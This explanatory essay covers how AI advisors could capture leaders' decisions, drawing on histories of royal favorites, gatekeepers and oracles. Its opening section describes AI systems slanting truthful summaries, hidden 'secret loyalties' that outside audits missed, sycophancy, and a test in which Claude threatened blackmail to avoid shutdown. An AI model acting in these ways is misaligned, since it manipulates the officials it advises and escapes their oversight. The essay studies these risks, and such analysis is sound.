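# Elite capture through AI advisors to leaders, executives and officials

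## What is elite capture by an AI advisor?

Elite capture by an AI advisor is a lasting state in which a powerful person's decisions serve the goals of an AI system, or of whoever controls that system, without that person's informed consent. An AI advisor is any AI system that a decision-maker consults for analysis, options, forecasts, drafts or recommendations. A decision-maker is anyone with the authority to decide, such as a president, minister, general, legislator or chief executive. Elite capture works on the few people who command armies, budgets and companies, whereas propaganda works on mass opinion.

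The definition excludes several similar cases. A single piece of bad advice, however harmful, is a mistake rather than capture, because capture lasts. A minister who knows that an expert comes from the steel industry, and listens with that in mind, is not captured, because the minister has consented to the influence. Heavy reliance on an AI advisor makes capture possible but is not evidence of it, since a leader who follows its recommendations every day is well advised if they serve the leader's own ends.

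Development economists use "elite capture" in an older sense, to describe local elites diverting money, land or services that a government or donor meant for a wider population. In Colombia, for example, the state transferred public land to private owners over two centuries, partly to relieve rural poverty. Where a rural elite already owned much of the land, the new plots ended up in its large farms. With AI advisors, the elite is instead the target of the capture. This is closer to regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. In both cases, officials keep their posts and powers while someone else's interests guide their decisions.

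### Influence without a false statement

In a hypothetical case, an energy minister must either extend the life of an old gas plant or pay for a power line to a neighboring country. She reads only an AI system's two-page summary of her department's 400-page file. The summary opens with last winter's near-blackout. It gives the cost of the line as a total, in billions, and the cost of the plant as a monthly sum per household. It mentions an engineer's memo on the plant's worn turbines in the last paragraph, under "other views". The minister decides to extend the plant. The only other options the summary lists are to build the line to its most expensive specification or to do nothing.

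Every sentence in the summary is true, so a fact-checker with the file would find nothing to correct. The minister could discover the tilt only by reading the 400 pages herself.

Graves (2026), in *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial*, describes the same thing happening to an intelligence analyst's morning brief. Before the analyst opens it, an AI agent has picked some reports and dropped others, ranked the facts, and framed the uncertainty in one direction. Graves's example is also hypothetical, but it is close to reality. She quotes the CIA's deputy director saying in April 2026 that AI tools would help "draft key judgments" within a couple of years.

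*Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (Cheng, Chan and colleagues, 2026) defines the harm that wording does on its own, which it calls rhetorical misalignment. This occurs when a real person who reads information in particular words gets a lower average payoff than a decision-maker who draws the right conclusions from the same information. It can happen even if every statement is accurate. In the study, 162 people who reported medical training answered medical licensing questions before and after reading an AI analysis. In about 2.8% of cases, on average across models, the participant abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one.

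Despite that figure, overall accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%, so the advice helped far more often than it hurt. The human experiment also does not separate the effect of wording from that of plain error, because the models were wrong in 35% of trials. It is more telling that 5.6% of participants who began with the right answer gave it up even when the model's answer was also right, although nobody had designed the models' analyses to mislead.

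### From useful tool to capture

The threat model has five steps: an AI system proves useful, gains trust, becomes the channel through which information arrives, shapes options and judgments, and finally changes important decisions.

Leaders come to trust an AI advisor when it has a record of being right. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive*, an early 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a hypothetical politician who dismisses an AI system's warning about an infrastructure bill. The state then spends $40 million on emergency repairs, and the politician learns to listen to the system. The lesson is sensible, but the system's record covers only questions whose answers eventually become known. The politician goes on to rely on that record for questions that are never resolved, such as whether a longtime human advisor is disloyal.

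A trusted system then gets more to read and sort, including files, messages and meeting notes, and the leader gradually loses an independent source to check it against. In the essay, the politician hears the charge against the advisor from the AI, the chief of staff, a think tank report and constituents' emails. Much of this traces back to the same AI, so together these confirmations may be worth no more than one.

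*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that an AI system's authority begins before any final choice, when the system helps define what the choice is about by turning need into a predicted cost and risk into a probability. The effect can be mundane. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* points out that when a legislative staffer asks a chatbot for policy options, one of them has to appear first.

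*Decision-aid or Controller?* (2023), a theoretical paper, models an algorithm that can only recommend, while a human judge makes the final decision. Recommendations can be enough to produce the decisions that the algorithm's designer wants, and the judge remains accountable for them. The method fails when the designer's ideal decision lies outside the range that the judge would accept. A summary would not persuade the energy minister to sell the national grid. But she would accept either a plant or a power line, so a recommendation could decide between them, and officials make many such choices over a career in government.

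An honest advisor and a capturing one look the same for most of this sequence, because both are useful, earn trust, and end up summarizing the files. These early signs are therefore weak evidence of capture, and an AI tool's popularity in a ministry does not by itself mean that capture is under way.

One commenter on the LessWrong essay doubted that the later steps would be so grave. The commenter argued that human technical experts are often misaligned with the politicians they advise, exaggerating threats from their own field or favoring one party, and that this is a problem but "it has not been deadly to democracies". AI advisors should be similar, in the commenter's view, unless leaders can't follow the arguments at all, even with help from rival advisors. The author replied that human experts reach few decision-makers and leave most of the thinking to them, while an AI advisor would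 be both executive assistant and trusted expert, and much of what the leader reads would pass through it.

The two views are closer than they sound. On both, it is dangerous for leaders to hand over their judgment, and the disagreement is about how soon and how completely they will do so. The commenter also thought "persuasion" was the wrong word for a temptation to defer to a competent system. That seems right, since no step in the sequence requires the AI to be unusually eloquent.

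### How training gives a model its dispositions

Most current AI advisors run on large language models. A language model is a program with billions of adjustable numbers. Training tunes these numbers until the program is good at predicting how a text continues. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual stages. Pretraining uses an enormous body of text. Instruction tuning uses curated examples of requests and suitable responses. Preference training uses pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected, to push the model toward the preferred kind. The later stages give the model a stable character, usually called the Assistant. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes the finished model as adept at predicting what this character might say.

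Developers shape that character without specifying all of it. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) sets out the hypothesis that pretraining teaches a model to imitate the many people who wrote its training text, and that later training assembles the Assistant from fragments of them. The Assistant may then inherit values that nobody chose. Developers choose other traits. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that far more capable future systems could readily help a politician pursue narrow self-interest or refuse to, and could flatter or challenge the people they advise.

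Three dispositions matter for capture. One is sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its user at the expense of accuracy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. People also trusted the sycophantic models more and were more inclined to return to them, so flattery helps an advisor complete the early steps of the threat model.

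Researchers have usually blamed sycophancy on preference training, reasoning that people reward flattery. Yang and colleagues tested three open models after each training stage and found that sycophancy after instruction tuning was already at least 92% of its level after preference training. Preference training raised it in only four of nine comparisons. These were small models, and the largest commercial systems may differ, but the result puts more of the responsibility on developers' choice of training text.

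A misaligned AI pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. The best-known demonstration is a test from June 2025, recounted by Graves, in which Anthropic gave its model Claude control of a fictional company's email. Claude found that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair, and it threatened to expose the affair. Most of the 16 models that Anthropic tested, from several developers, showed some propensity to blackmail. In May 2026 Anthropic reported a blackmail rate "near zero" for Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) proposes that governments vet AI models much as they vet staff with security clearances, but cautions that misbehavior in adversarial tests may not carry over to ordinary use.

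A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition, built into an AI system, to serve a particular person or group, whom researchers call the principal. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) compares such a system to a spy who appears to serve an institution while working for someone else. Some secret loyalties would act only on a narrow trigger, such as a password, while others would have the model look for ways to help the principal in every conversation. Forethought judged in April 2025 that it would be very difficult to put a secret loyalty into a prominent system without anyone noticing. According to *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026), researchers have since trained simple versions into openly available models, and audits that relied on questioning the models from outside failed to detect them.

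### Three origins, and the direction of bad advice

The minister's summary could have been slanted by a misaligned AI pursuing its own aims, by people using the system to pursue theirs, or by drift that nobody intended. Each cause would produce a different pattern across many pieces of advice.

A misaligned AI's advice would favor whatever furthered the AI's own aims. It might recommend the gas plant, for example, because the plant supplies the data centers it runs on. It would probably give excellent advice on most subjects, to keep the minister's trust, and bad advice on a few, such as oversight of AI or which human experts to hear from. The minister's own opinions would affect how the AI presented its advice more than what it recommended. Asking which person or company benefits might not reveal the bias. A weakness of this prediction is that it depends on knowing the AI's aims, which an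 outsider may be unable to guess.

When a developer, insider or foreign state acts through an AI advisor, an identifiable party gains. Forethought considers executives of leading AI companies the most likely source of secret loyalties, and also names government officials, senior employees and foreign adversaries. It adds that a secretly loyal system could give misleading advice to its principal's opponents, so the quality of the advice would depend on who was asking. The Foundation for American Innovation worries about the US executive branch in particular, because executive agencies have good reason to check whether a model is loyal to a company or a foreign power but little reason to check whether it is loyal to the executive itself.

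Commercial capture can happen without a conspiracy. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) says that developers may steer AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, toward their own interests, and that no US rule requires them to disclose the conflict. In all these cases an investigator can run a test, such as changing the gas plant's owner, keeping every other fact the same, and checking whether the summary changes.

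Sycophancy makes an advisor's answers drift toward the user's own views. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reports an earlier test in which models affirmed whichever side of a moral conflict the user took in 48% of cases. If the minister had let slip that she liked the gas plant, her summary would favor it, and her successor, who detests it, would get the opposite summary from the same file. A built-in leaning instead pushes every user the same way, on trivial questions as well as serious ones, whether or not anyone profits.

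Drift fits the definition of capture only loosely. A summary that echoes the minister's own preference serves no one else except a company that wants her to keep using its product. Such summaries may still lead to terrible decisions, and they build trust that a misaligned AI or a hidden principal could later exploit. An accidental bias can also become capture in the full sense if the developer notices that the bias benefits the company and leaves it in place.

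The origins sometimes overlap. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats sycophancy as an example of misalignment, because developers did not intend it. A badly designed training signal could accidentally make a model loyal to its company's chief executive, a possibility that *How do secret loyalties differ from other schemer* includes alongside deliberate tampering. Something similar may have happened in July 2025, when users found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, was looking up Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. According to *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, xAI called this unintended and traced it to the model's knowledge of who had made it. An official who asked Grok such a question that month could have received advice tilted toward Musk's opinions, whether or not anyone at xAI had planned it.

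## How did royal favorites, eunuchs and gatekeepers come to dominate rulers?

Rulers have fallen under the control of their advisors, or seemed to, for more than two thousand years. The best-known of these advisors include a Roman guard commander, a Chinese eunuch who could not read, a Spanish duke, an American first lady and an old friend of a South Korean president. All five became gatekeepers, people who control which visitors and papers reach a decision-maker, and this gave them far more power than any office they held.

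### Who could reach the ruler

Lucius Aelius Sejanus commanded the bodyguard of Tiberius, who ruled Rome from 14 to 37 CE. According to the Roman historian Tacitus, Sejanus encouraged the aging emperor to move somewhere quieter than Rome. He expected to control who could visit Tiberius there, and most of the imperial mail too, since soldiers carried it. Tiberius left in 26. On the journey south, rocks fell on his dinner party in a seaside cave, and rescuers found Sejanus on his hands and knees, shielding the emperor. In *Seianus Augustus*, Champlin (2012) recounts that Tiberius trusted him absolutely from then on. The next year the emperor settled on Capri, an island with few landing places, and he never returned to Rome.

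Sejanus was now the main link between the island and the capital. Senators waited for him day and night on the shore opposite Capri, and people said that nobody could become consul without his help. Cassius Dio reports in book 58 of his *Roman History* that the emperor's companions told Sejanus everything Tiberius said or did, while no one told Tiberius what Sejanus was doing. Tiberius therefore had little way to check Sejanus's charges against the imperial family. He exiled his daughter-in-law Agrippina and one of her sons, and imprisoned another.

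It is unclear how Tiberius learned enough to turn on Sejanus. The historian Josephus, writing about sixty years later, says that the emperor's sister-in-law Antonia sent a trusted slave to Capri with a letter. If so, it took only one message outside the usual channel. Tiberius secretly gave command of the guard to another officer and spread a rumor that Sejanus was about to receive powers close to his own. On October 18, AD 31, Sejanus hurried to the Senate to hear a letter from the emperor. It was long and rambling, mildly critical in places, and ended with an order to arrest him, and he was dead by nightfall. According to Cassius Dio, in the trials that followed, Romans condemned Sejanus's supporters for measures that they themselves had voted for.

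The Duke of Lerma controlled access to Philip III of Spain. When Philip came to the throne in 1598, aged 20, Lerma took charge of the royal bedchamber and stables, which kept him beside the king indoors and out. He filled the household with relatives and clients. In 1601 he got Philip to move the whole court from Madrid to Valladolid, where Lerma had been buying property. The move also took Philip away from his grandmother, who distrusted Lerma. In 1612 Philip told his councils to obey Lerma's orders as if Philip had given them himself. Lerma's family grew enormously rich, and most of the people who might have complained to the king owed their positions to Lerma.

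Lerma's son, the Duke of Uceda, used the same closeness to the king to push his father out in 1618. Lerma had become a cardinal a few months earlier, which protected him from prosecution. His secretary, Rodrigo Calderón, had no such protection and was executed in 1621.

### What the ruler read

A ruler who stays in the palace can also lose sight of the government when others handle its paperwork. The Tianqi emperor of China, who came to the throne as a teenager in 1620, preferred carpentry to ruling. Officials sent him formal memorials, his senior ministers drafted replies, and eunuchs in a palace office called the Directorate of Ceremonial wrote out his decisions in red ink. The eunuch Wei Zhongxian had served the emperor's meals when the emperor was a small child, and was close to the emperor's wet nurse, Madame Ke. Although he was illiterate, Wei rose to a senior post in the Directorate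 and later ran the secret police too.

Complaints about Wei and the emperor's answers to them now had to pass through an office that Wei dominated. Tianqi could not easily learn what his officials thought, and they could not tell whether an edict expressed his wishes or Wei's. In 1624 Yang Lian, a leader of the Donglin faction of strict Confucian officials, accused Wei of 24 crimes. The emperor took no action. The next year the imperial police arrested Yang and five other Donglin leaders, who all died after torture. Over two years the regime demoted or purged hundreds of suspected sympathizers.

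Wei lost power soon after his patron, Tianqi, died in September 1627. By mid-December Tianqi's successor had exiled Wei, who hanged himself at an inn on the way. The Donglin survivors returned to favor, but The China Project's *This Week in China's History* judges that they had few practical answers to the troubles of the dynasty, which fell in 1644.

Edith Wilson became a gatekeeper when her husband, President Woodrow Wilson, had a severe stroke on October 2, 1919, during a fight with the Senate over the Treaty of Versailles and American membership of the League of Nations. She and his doctor, Cary Grayson, hid the stroke's severity from Congress and the public. For months, papers for the president went to her first, and she decided which ones merited his limited strength and summarized them for him. In her memoir she called this a "stewardship" and insisted that she had never made a decision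 on public affairs, except about what was important and when to bring it to him, which is most of what a gatekeeper does.

Its clearest effects were unanswered letters and vacant posts. Lord Grey, a special British envoy, spent months in Washington and went home without seeing the president. Edward House, once Wilson's closest adviser, wrote in November 1919 to suggest a way out of the deadlock over the treaty. He got no reply, and Wilson may never have seen the letters. The Senate rejected the treaty for the last time in March 1920. Edith Wilson is hard to blame for that, because by her own account she begged her husband to accept the Senate's conditions, and he refused. He stayed in office until his term ended in 1921.

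Park Geun-hye, who became president of South Korea in 2013, had known Choi Soon-sil for decades. Choi's father, the leader of a religious sect, had won Park's trust in the 1970s by claiming to bring messages from her murdered mother. Choi held no government post. In October 2016 the broadcaster JTBC found a tablet holding drafts of presidential speeches, which Choi had received before Park delivered them. Investigators established that a presidential aide had been sending Choi confidential papers, and that she had edited texts, changed Park's schedule and suggested people for official posts. At Park's request, large companies had also given about 77 billion won to two foundations under Choi's influence. Parliament impeached Park that December, the Constitutional Court removed her from office in March 2017, and both women went to prison.

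Park said she had not known Choi was profiting from their friendship. The courts disagreed and convicted the two of taking bribes together. On the courts' view, Park consented, so this was not capture of the president in the strict sense. Her ministers and voters, however, could not see whose advice she was following.

### Why rulers chose dependents

Ming emperors could choose from thousands of scholars who had passed the civil service exams, yet they gave some of their most sensitive work to eunuchs. A eunuch had no children to put on the throne and no standing without his master's favor. Many rulers have reasoned that such a servant is safe because he would lose everything if they fell.

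*Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), by the economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, models a dictator's choice of deputy, or vizier, as a trade-off between loyalty and competence. An enemy may ask the vizier to join a plot, and a competent vizier is dangerous because he is better at judging which plots will succeed.

Suppose one plot in five would succeed with the vizier's help, and none without it. Staying loyal is worth 1 to him, joining a successful plot is worth 3, and joining a failed one is worth 0, because the dictator kills him. A vizier who cannot tell which plots would succeed expects only 0.6 from treason (a one-in-five chance of 3), so he stays loyal. A vizier who can tell waits for a plot that would succeed and gets 3. The dictator would have to triple his reward to keep him loyal, and promises of future rewards do little, since a fallen dictator cannot deliver them.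 Insecure dictators therefore have the most reason to hire mediocre viziers.

One of the two economists later called this a "toy model", useful for the rough idea but not for precise forecasts, in The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013). Zakharov (2016), in *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, finds a similar trade-off because a capable subordinate can expect to do well under the next ruler and so has less reason to protect the current one. The political scientist Scott Gehlbach has described another model, still in progress, in which the subordinate can try to take the dictator's place.

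The historical cases fit the theory unevenly, with Wei fitting it best. Lerma was a high nobleman, and Champlin shows that Sejanus, usually cast as an upstart, had consuls among his close relatives. Even on the day Sejanus was arrested, the presiding consul did not dare put a death sentence to a general vote because he feared Sejanus's family and friends.

The theory also deals only with the danger of overthrow, which a dependent servant reduces. A gatekeeper has no need to overthrow a ruler whose decisions he already shapes. Wei shaped Tianqi's decisions without any claim to the throne, and he had every reason to keep Tianqi alive and in power. AI advisors may seem to let leaders escape the trade-off, because they are competent and have no family, faction or claim to office. A leader who fears rivals might therefore confide in such a system more readily than in any colleague, which could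 give it the kind of influence Wei had.

### Han Fei and Machiavelli on counsel

Han Fei, a Chinese philosopher of the third century BCE, warned rulers that ministers would try to take over by shutting the ruler in, taking control of the state's wealth, issuing orders on their own authority, handing out favors in their own names and building factions. In his example, a minister in the state of Song proposed that the ruler grant the rewards, since people love them, and leave the punishments to him, since people hate them. The ruler agreed. His subjects soon feared the minister instead, and the minister took control of the state.

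Han Fei advised rulers to conceal their wishes, because ministers who know them will tailor what they say. He also advised rulers to compare reports from different people and hold each official to the results he promised. This takes work, which Tianqi avoided. According to the traditional account, a rival adviser turned the king of Qin against Han Fei himself, who died in prison before he could learn that the king had changed his mind.

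Machiavelli was less suspicious of ministers and harder on princes. In chapter 22 of *The Prince*, written around 1513, he says that people first judge a ruler's mind by the men around him. He argues that a minister who thinks more of himself than of the prince will never be a good one, and that the prince should keep a good minister loyal with wealth and honors. In chapter 23, on flatterers, he warns that a prince loses respect if anyone may tell him the truth. He advises the prince to choose a few wise men and let only them speak freely, and only on the matters he asks about. The prince should question them on everything and then decide alone.

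Machiavelli adds that a prince without good judgment cannot be well advised, because he needs judgment to choose among his advisors. The one exception is a prince who happens to put himself entirely in the hands of a single very able man, but that would not last, because such a man would soon take his state from him.

### Were the favorites really in charge?

Tacitus followed most historians in blaming Sejanus for the emperor Tiberius's retreat from Rome, but he had doubts because Tiberius stayed away for another six years after Sejanus died. More generally, if a ruler's decisions stay the same after an advisor is gone, they were probably the ruler's own.

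The Duke of Buckingham, the favorite of James I and Charles I of England, looks less powerful by this standard than his enemies believed. Parliament blamed him for failed wars and tried to impeach him in 1626, and a disgruntled army officer stabbed him to death in 1628. The following year Charles quarreled with Parliament again, dissolved it and governed without one for eleven years. The test can mislead, because a ruler may keep opinions an advisor gave him. Still, Buckingham's case counts against the idea that removing the favorite frees the king.

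Favorites were often useful to the rulers they supposedly controlled. The historian Antonio Feros has argued that Lerma's position strengthened royal authority by keeping the king away from the daily contest for favors. Dardess (2002), in *Blood and History in China*, describes the purge of the Donglin as the work of the emperor and Wei together. He also notes that the Donglin's many opponents in government rallied behind Wei, and that in 1626 they inflicted a first defeat on the Jurchens, the northeastern enemies who later conquered China. Some of what Wei did was ordinary factional politics carried to a horrifying extreme.

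Denouncing an "evil counsellor" was also safer than denouncing a king. Rebels in northern England in 1536 demanded the removal of Henry VIII's minister Thomas Cromwell while professing loyalty to Henry. Parliament used much the same language when it raised an army against Charles I in 1642. Dardess stresses that the Donglin officials never thought of challenging the emperor's power to decide, even as his police tortured them. The blame fell on Wei and Madame Ke instead.

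Much of the evidence about them came from their enemies. Yang Lian had invented some of his 24 charges, and The China Project's *Donglin movement* (2021) finds sexism and self-righteousness in the attacks on Wei and Ke. Champlin calls the surviving accounts of Sejanus "thoroughly distorted by the outcome" and agrees with earlier scholars that there is no good evidence he plotted against Tiberius. The evidence for the modern cases is stronger because it comes from Edith Wilson's own memoir and the files that Choi received. There is no serious doubt that gatekeeping occurred in both cases, but it is unclear how many decisions it changed.

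A more basic problem is that the famous cases are a skewed sample, because most became famous when the advisor fell. An advisor who controlled a ruler for life without arousing suspicion would appear in the records as a faithful minister. The Roman satirist Juvenal recognized this when he wrote that the crowd that cursed Sejanus would have been hailing him as emperor if Tiberius had died first.

Honest gatekeepers are also missing from these stories. Tian Yi, a eunuch with a reputation for integrity, served three Ming emperors over 63 years and headed the Directorate of Ceremonial, which Wei later dominated. He left no scandal for novelists or historians to retell. Leaving out servants like him makes capture look more common than it was, while undiscovered captures make it look rarer, so nobody can work out from these stories how often a gatekeeper captures a ruler.

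The favorites who fell had also made themselves conspicuous. Romans put up statues of Sejanus across the empire, Chinese officials built temples to Wei, and company donations to Choi's foundations left a record. An advisor who didn't want money or honors would be harder to catch.

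## Why did rulers trust oracles, astrologers and diviners?

Rulers have often taken counsel from gods, stars and animal bones, which seemed to have no family or faction to favor. Many rulers sincerely believed in these sources, and consulting them was politically useful even when the answer contained no information. But someone still had to frame the question, deliver the answer and explain it, and whoever controlled one of those steps could steer the ruler.

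### What a consultation did for a ruler

Some rulers wanted proof before they trusted an oracle. In one story, Croesus, king of Lydia in the sixth century BCE, sent messengers to seven oracles to ask what he was doing at that moment. The priestess at Delphi, in central Greece, answered correctly that he was boiling a tortoise and a lamb in a bronze pot. He then asked her whether to attack Persia. She replied that if he did, he would destroy a great empire, so he attacked and lost his own empire. The story is probably a legend, but it illustrates a real mistake. Croesus trusted the oracle's answer about the war, which he couldn't check, because it had answered his test question correctly.

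A god's answer could settle a quarrel that no human judge could, because neither side suspected the god of favoring the other. Good signs could also steady an army, because a soldier who heard of them could expect the men beside him to stand firm. Greek commanders had seers with them on the battlefield. One seer wrote "victory of the king" in ink on a fresh liver, according to *The Power of Prophecy from Apollo to AI*, a Literary Hub extract from philosopher Carissa Véliz's 2026 book. If the army lost anyway, the commander could say he had only followed the gods' advice.

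Many methods of divination rely on chance. For example, a Christian might open the Bible at random and take the first passage as guidance. In *The GPT Oracle* (Fortune, 2026), the anthropologist Webb Keane and the AI researcher Ambuj Tewari argue that chance made such answers look disinterested, since nobody appeared to have chosen them.

Chance may also have had a practical use. The Naskapi, caribou hunters in Labrador, heated a caribou's shoulder blade over coals and read the cracks as a map of where to hunt. In 1957 the sociologist Omar Khayyam Moore suggested that the cracks made their choice of hunting ground random. Hunters tend to go back to places where they have done well, and the animals learn to avoid those places. Suppose there are two valleys, and the hunters go north on seven days out of ten. A herd that has learned this stays in the south, and the hunters find it on only three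 days. If they choose at random, with equal odds, they find the herd half the time wherever it goes.

Critics replied that the hunters did not randomize, that hunting did not drive the rise and fall of caribou numbers, and that people who use such devices interpret the results to fit their own preferences. The last objection is the most serious, because a hunter who reads the bone to suit himself has made the choice, not the bone. Rulers and their rivals interpreted oracles in much the same way.

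### Delphi

At Delphi a priestess called the Pythia spoke for the god Apollo. The town's income came from its visitors, who each had to provide a sheep for sacrifice. They might wait days or weeks for an answer, although important people could go ahead of others. The Greek historian Herodotus describes two occasions when powerful people corrupted the priestess.

The first involved the Alcmaeonids, an Athenian family exiled by the city's tyrants. They settled at Delphi and bribed the Pythia to tell every Spartan who came, on public or private business, to set Athens free. Sparta's envoys kept bringing home the same command and had no reason to suspect that one family was behind it. The Spartans were close friends of the tyrants but sent an army against them because "the god's will weighed with them more than the will of man". That army failed, and a second one drove the tyrants out in 510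 BCE. Herodotus recounts that when the Spartans later learned of the plot, they were furious at having expelled their friends for an ungrateful city.

If the story is true, the oracle made a state act against its own inclinations. However, Herodotus attributes the story to the Athenians and later writes as if the bribery were uncertain. A treatise from Aristotle's school says that Sparta also resented the tyrants' friendship with Argos, its old enemy, so the Spartans may have needed less persuading than they later claimed.

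In the second case, a king used the oracle to get what he already wanted. Sparta had two kings at a time, and around 491 BCE one of them, Cleomenes, wanted to get rid of the other, Demaratus. An ally of Cleomenes claimed that Demaratus was not the previous king's son, and the Spartans could not agree whether this was true. Herodotus writes that Cleomenes arranged for the question to go to Delphi and won over Cobon, the most powerful man there, who persuaded the priestess to say that the claim was true. Demaratus lost his throne. When the scheme was discovered, Cobon went into exile and the priestess lost her post, but Demaratus never became king again.

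### Roman augury

Roman magistrates had to ask whether Jupiter approved before they held an election, passed a law or fought a battle. They looked for the answer in lightning, the flight of birds or the appetite of sacred chickens. Priests called augurs, who were often politicians too, ruled on what the signs meant. Magistrates only ever asked whether to go ahead that day, so the signs could stop or delay a plan but not replace it with a different one.

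This made augury useful as a veto. In 44 BCE Mark Antony, then both consul and augur, wanted to stop Dolabella from becoming consul. As the Dickinson College Commentaries explain, he announced in advance that he would use his religious veto, let the voting go ahead, and waited until it was nearly over to pronounce the formula that invalidated it. A consul could deliberately watch the sky for signs, but an augur could report only those that appeared during the proceedings. Cicero, himself an augur, mocked Antony for knowing beforehand what he would see. After Julius Caesar died a few weeks later, Antony needed allies and accepted Dolabella as consul.

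Cicero wrote *On Divination* in the same year. In a passage translated by the Cambridge School Classics Project (2017), he noted that lightning on the left was an excellent omen for everything except an election, and concluded that Rome's leaders had made this exception for political reasons. He also complained that keepers starved the sacred chickens so that they would eat greedily, which counted as a good sign. He still wanted to keep augury, out of respect for popular opinion and because it was useful to the state.

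In *Roman Republican Augury* (2019), the historian Lindsay Driediger-Murphy argues that augury could give answers that the person asking did not want, and that Romans expected Jupiter to prevail when it did. She disputes the view that they simply made up the signs they wanted. A veto that everyone thought fraudulent would have been little use to Antony. Even so, vetoes did not always work. In 59 BCE the consul Bibulus tried to block Caesar's laws by staying at home and declaring that he was watching the sky, but Caesar passed them anyway.

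### The Tibetan state oracle

Since the seventeenth century, Tibet's government, now in exile in India, has consulted the Nechung oracle, a monk who speaks for a protector deity while in a trance. *The Nechung Oracle and the Construction of Identity in the Tibetan Diaspora* (Choedon, 2021) reports that the council of ministers consults the oracle twice a year and on special occasions. A monk from the oracle's monastery writes down the oracle's words and passes them to a government department, which also pays the oracle a monthly allowance. The government usually keeps these consultations private, so outsiders would have little chance of noticing if someone had influenced the oracle or altered the transcript.

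The oracle's record is mixed. The exiled writer Jamyang Norbu says that during the British invasion of 1904 it promised the Tibetan militia the support of heavenly armies, and British troops then killed 700 Tibetans in a day. Norbu complains that people "avoid responsibility by asking that oracle". In March 1959, with Chinese forces closing in, the oracle insisted that the Dalai Lama flee to India and drew him a map of the route. He left at once and reached India safely.

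The Dalai Lama's escape is the best evidence that the oracle changed history, but that evidence is ambiguous. By his account, the oracle had told him some days earlier to stay and keep talking to the Chinese, and he had doubted that advice. When it told him to leave, the danger was already obvious to everyone around him. The second answer may have done more to set the timing and help his officials accept the decision than to determine whether he left.

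Choedon surveyed 68 Tibetans, mostly in India, and 52 said they believed in the oracle. Fourteen cited the escape as proof of its reliability, while only three said it had not helped Tibetans in the past. Another 14 objected to consulting it on political matters, and one asked what use parliament was if the government consulted the oracle. When a member of the exile parliament made the same objection in 2017 and imitated the oracle's voice, protesters in three countries denounced him, and some accused him of opposing the Dalai Lama. A leader's trust in an advisor can make criticism of the advisor look like disloyalty to the leader.

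### Ronald Reagan's schedule

Joan Quigley, a San Francisco astrologer, began advising Nancy Reagan regularly after a gunman wounded President Reagan in March 1981. The First Lady wanted to know which days were safe for him. She paid Quigley through a third party and passed on her advice to the president's staff. According to HeraldNet's *Ronald Reagan's astrologer dies at 87*, the president knew about the consultations and warned his wife that they might look odd if they became public.

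The Reagan White House's use of an astrologer became public in 1988, in a memoir by Donald Regan, a former chief of staff. Regan wrote that an astrologer, whose name he did not know, had cleared "virtually every major move and decision" in advance. He kept a calendar with good days in green and bad days in red. The Paris Review's *Joan Quigley, Ronald Reagan's Guide to the Stars* (2018) reproduces a list of dates for early 1986, with entries such as "no public exposure" and "stay home". The list includes 20 of the 31 days in March.

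Nancy Reagan replied in her own memoir that astrology was one factor in the schedule, never the only one, and that "no political decision was ever based on it". Quigley then published her own account, which the Los Angeles Times' *Nancy Reagan turned to astrology in White House to protect her husband* (2016) reports alongside the First Lady's. Quigley said she had timed all the president's press conferences, and took credit for softening his attitude to the Soviet Union. The Hoover Institution, which holds Quigley's papers, says that she and Nancy Reagan sometimes set Air Force One's takeoff times to the minute and chose favorable times for summits with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev.

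All three had reasons to slant their accounts. Regan blamed the First Lady for forcing him out in 1987, she was embarrassed, and Quigley had a reputation to promote. They agree that Quigley influenced the timing of events, so that claim is fairly reliable. The evidence that she influenced policy is much weaker, since it rests mainly on her own word and Regan's sweeping phrase. Even her control over dates was incomplete. Reagan gave a televised address on Nicaragua on the evening of March 16, 1986, a date marked "very bad" on her list.

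Nancy Reagan's distinction between the schedule and politics is less clear than it sounds. Donald Regan called the schedule "the single most potent tool in the White House", and a president who stays out of sight for two weeks can't use those weeks to win support for a bill. Quigley influenced the schedule without holding any official post, and most of the people who had to work around her dates did not know who she was.

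### Did oracles change decisions or approve them?

In most consultations, oracles probably approved plans that already existed. A city that asked whether to found a colony, for example, had usually been considering it already. Joseph Fontenrose, a classicist who catalogued the answers from Delphi in 1978, found that the best-attested ones were mostly plain instructions or approvals, often on religious matters. The riddling prophecies are largely legend.

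An oracle's approval still mattered when opinion was divided, as it was in Sparta over Demaratus. Oracles seem to have had the most independent influence over timing, where the person asking had no strong preference, and in cases like that of the Alcmaeonids, where someone influencing the oracle had a definite aim.

Oracles' reputation for accuracy is poor evidence that they were influential or wise, because their keepers often controlled the record. In the second century CE, Alexander of Abonoteichus ran a successful oracle on the Black Sea, using a snake in a mask. The satirist Lucian, his bitter enemy, reported that Alexander opened sealed questions with a hot needle, answered them, and resealed them. Lucian also reported that when events proved an answer wrong, Alexander destroyed the record and replaced it with a more suitable one. The oracle promised the emperor Marcus Aurelius a victory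 over the Marcomanni, a Germanic people. The Romans lost, but the cult kept flourishing.

### Are AI advisors oracles?

Several commentators have compared AI systems to oracles. Véliz calls AI the new oracle of Delphi in the podcast *Prophecy, Prediction, and Power with Carissa Véliz* (2026). Keane and Tewari argue that people grant AI authority partly because even its designers can't fully explain how it reaches an answer.

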